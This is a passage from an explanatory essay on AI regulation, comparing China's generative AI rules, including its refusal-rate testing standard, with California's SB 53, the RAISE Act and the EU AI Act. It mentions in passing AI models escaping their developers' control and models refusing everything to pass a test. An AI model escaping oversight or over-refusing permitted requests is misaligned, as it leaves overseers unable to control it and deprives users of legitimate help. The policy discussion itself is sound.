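China regulated generative AI sooner than any democracy. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules in April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August. A company that offers the public a chatbot able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the state. More than 300 services had registered by spring 2025. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images and sound.

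Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessments, companies must prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer and check that it refuses at least 95 per cent of them. They must also prepare at least 500 that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

Chinese regulators can also penalize large companies heavily. In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration fined the ride-hailing firm Didi about $1.2 billion for violations involving customers' data, more than a thousand times the maximum fine for a single violation of California's SB 53. If a country's safety depended only on controlling private companies, China's system would have clear advantages over the American one.

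Much of that power protects the Communist Party, however. The 2023 rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and many of the questions a model must refuse are political. Testing whether a chatbot criticises the Party shows little about whether it could help someone make a disease or escape its developers' control. A government-backed framework in 2025 discussed a possible loss of control over AI, but companies do not have to follow it.

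The rules also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. China has no independent courts to fill this gap. In 2017 the head of its Supreme People's Court told judges to reject judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. Chinese courts do sometimes protect people from companies, as in 2020, when a Hangzhou court ordered a wildlife park to delete the facial data of a visitor who had sued it. But Beraja and colleagues found that the police use facial recognition against protesters, and nobody could expect a Chinese judge to stop them, or to block a national leader's order because it punished a critic.

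Democracies therefore have an advantage mostly in restraining the state, though it is smaller than it might be because the EU exempts national security from its AI Act and American courts have not set limits on military AI. China can act faster against companies. A democracy could gain some of that speed by letting its regulators write technical rules quickly, subject to review by judges and legislators, as many already do for medicines and aircraft.

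### Is the law too late?

Optimists can read these three years as evidence that scrutiny works, though slowly. Newsom vetoed one bill and signed another a year later. The companies disclosed frightening incidents, and investigators began to ask questions. The accord gained deadlines within about two months. In 2022, few governments had anyone who could test a frontier model, and now several do. After the next warning, legislators can build on these arrangements much faster than they could have started from nothing.

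A pessimist would point out that none of this prevented the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 had been in force for six months, and the companies themselves responded fastest, by pausing some of their work. The strictest proposals have either failed, as SB 1047 did, or started late. If AI systems soon do most of the work of improving their successors, a law that takes five years to enforce may govern models nobody uses any more. Companies that grow this fast will also have more money to spend on politics each time a legislature tries again to regulate them.

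How quickly a law goes out of date depends on what it regulates. Within a few years, a fixed threshold of computing power becomes a poor guide to which models need regulation. But duties to report incidents, protect employees who speak up or let inspectors in apply equally well to much stronger models, so legislators do not have to predict what those models will be able to do. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain several such duties, which makes them more durable than their critics suggest.

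Even durable reporting rules don't give anyone the power to stop a dangerous project. Of these laws, only the EU's clearly lets a regulator order a general-purpose model off the market, and that power applies to models that companies offer in Europe. A company might train a dangerous model in an American laboratory and use it only there, to build its next model. California could require the company to report some of the risks, but neither SB 53 nor the accord lets an official make it stop.
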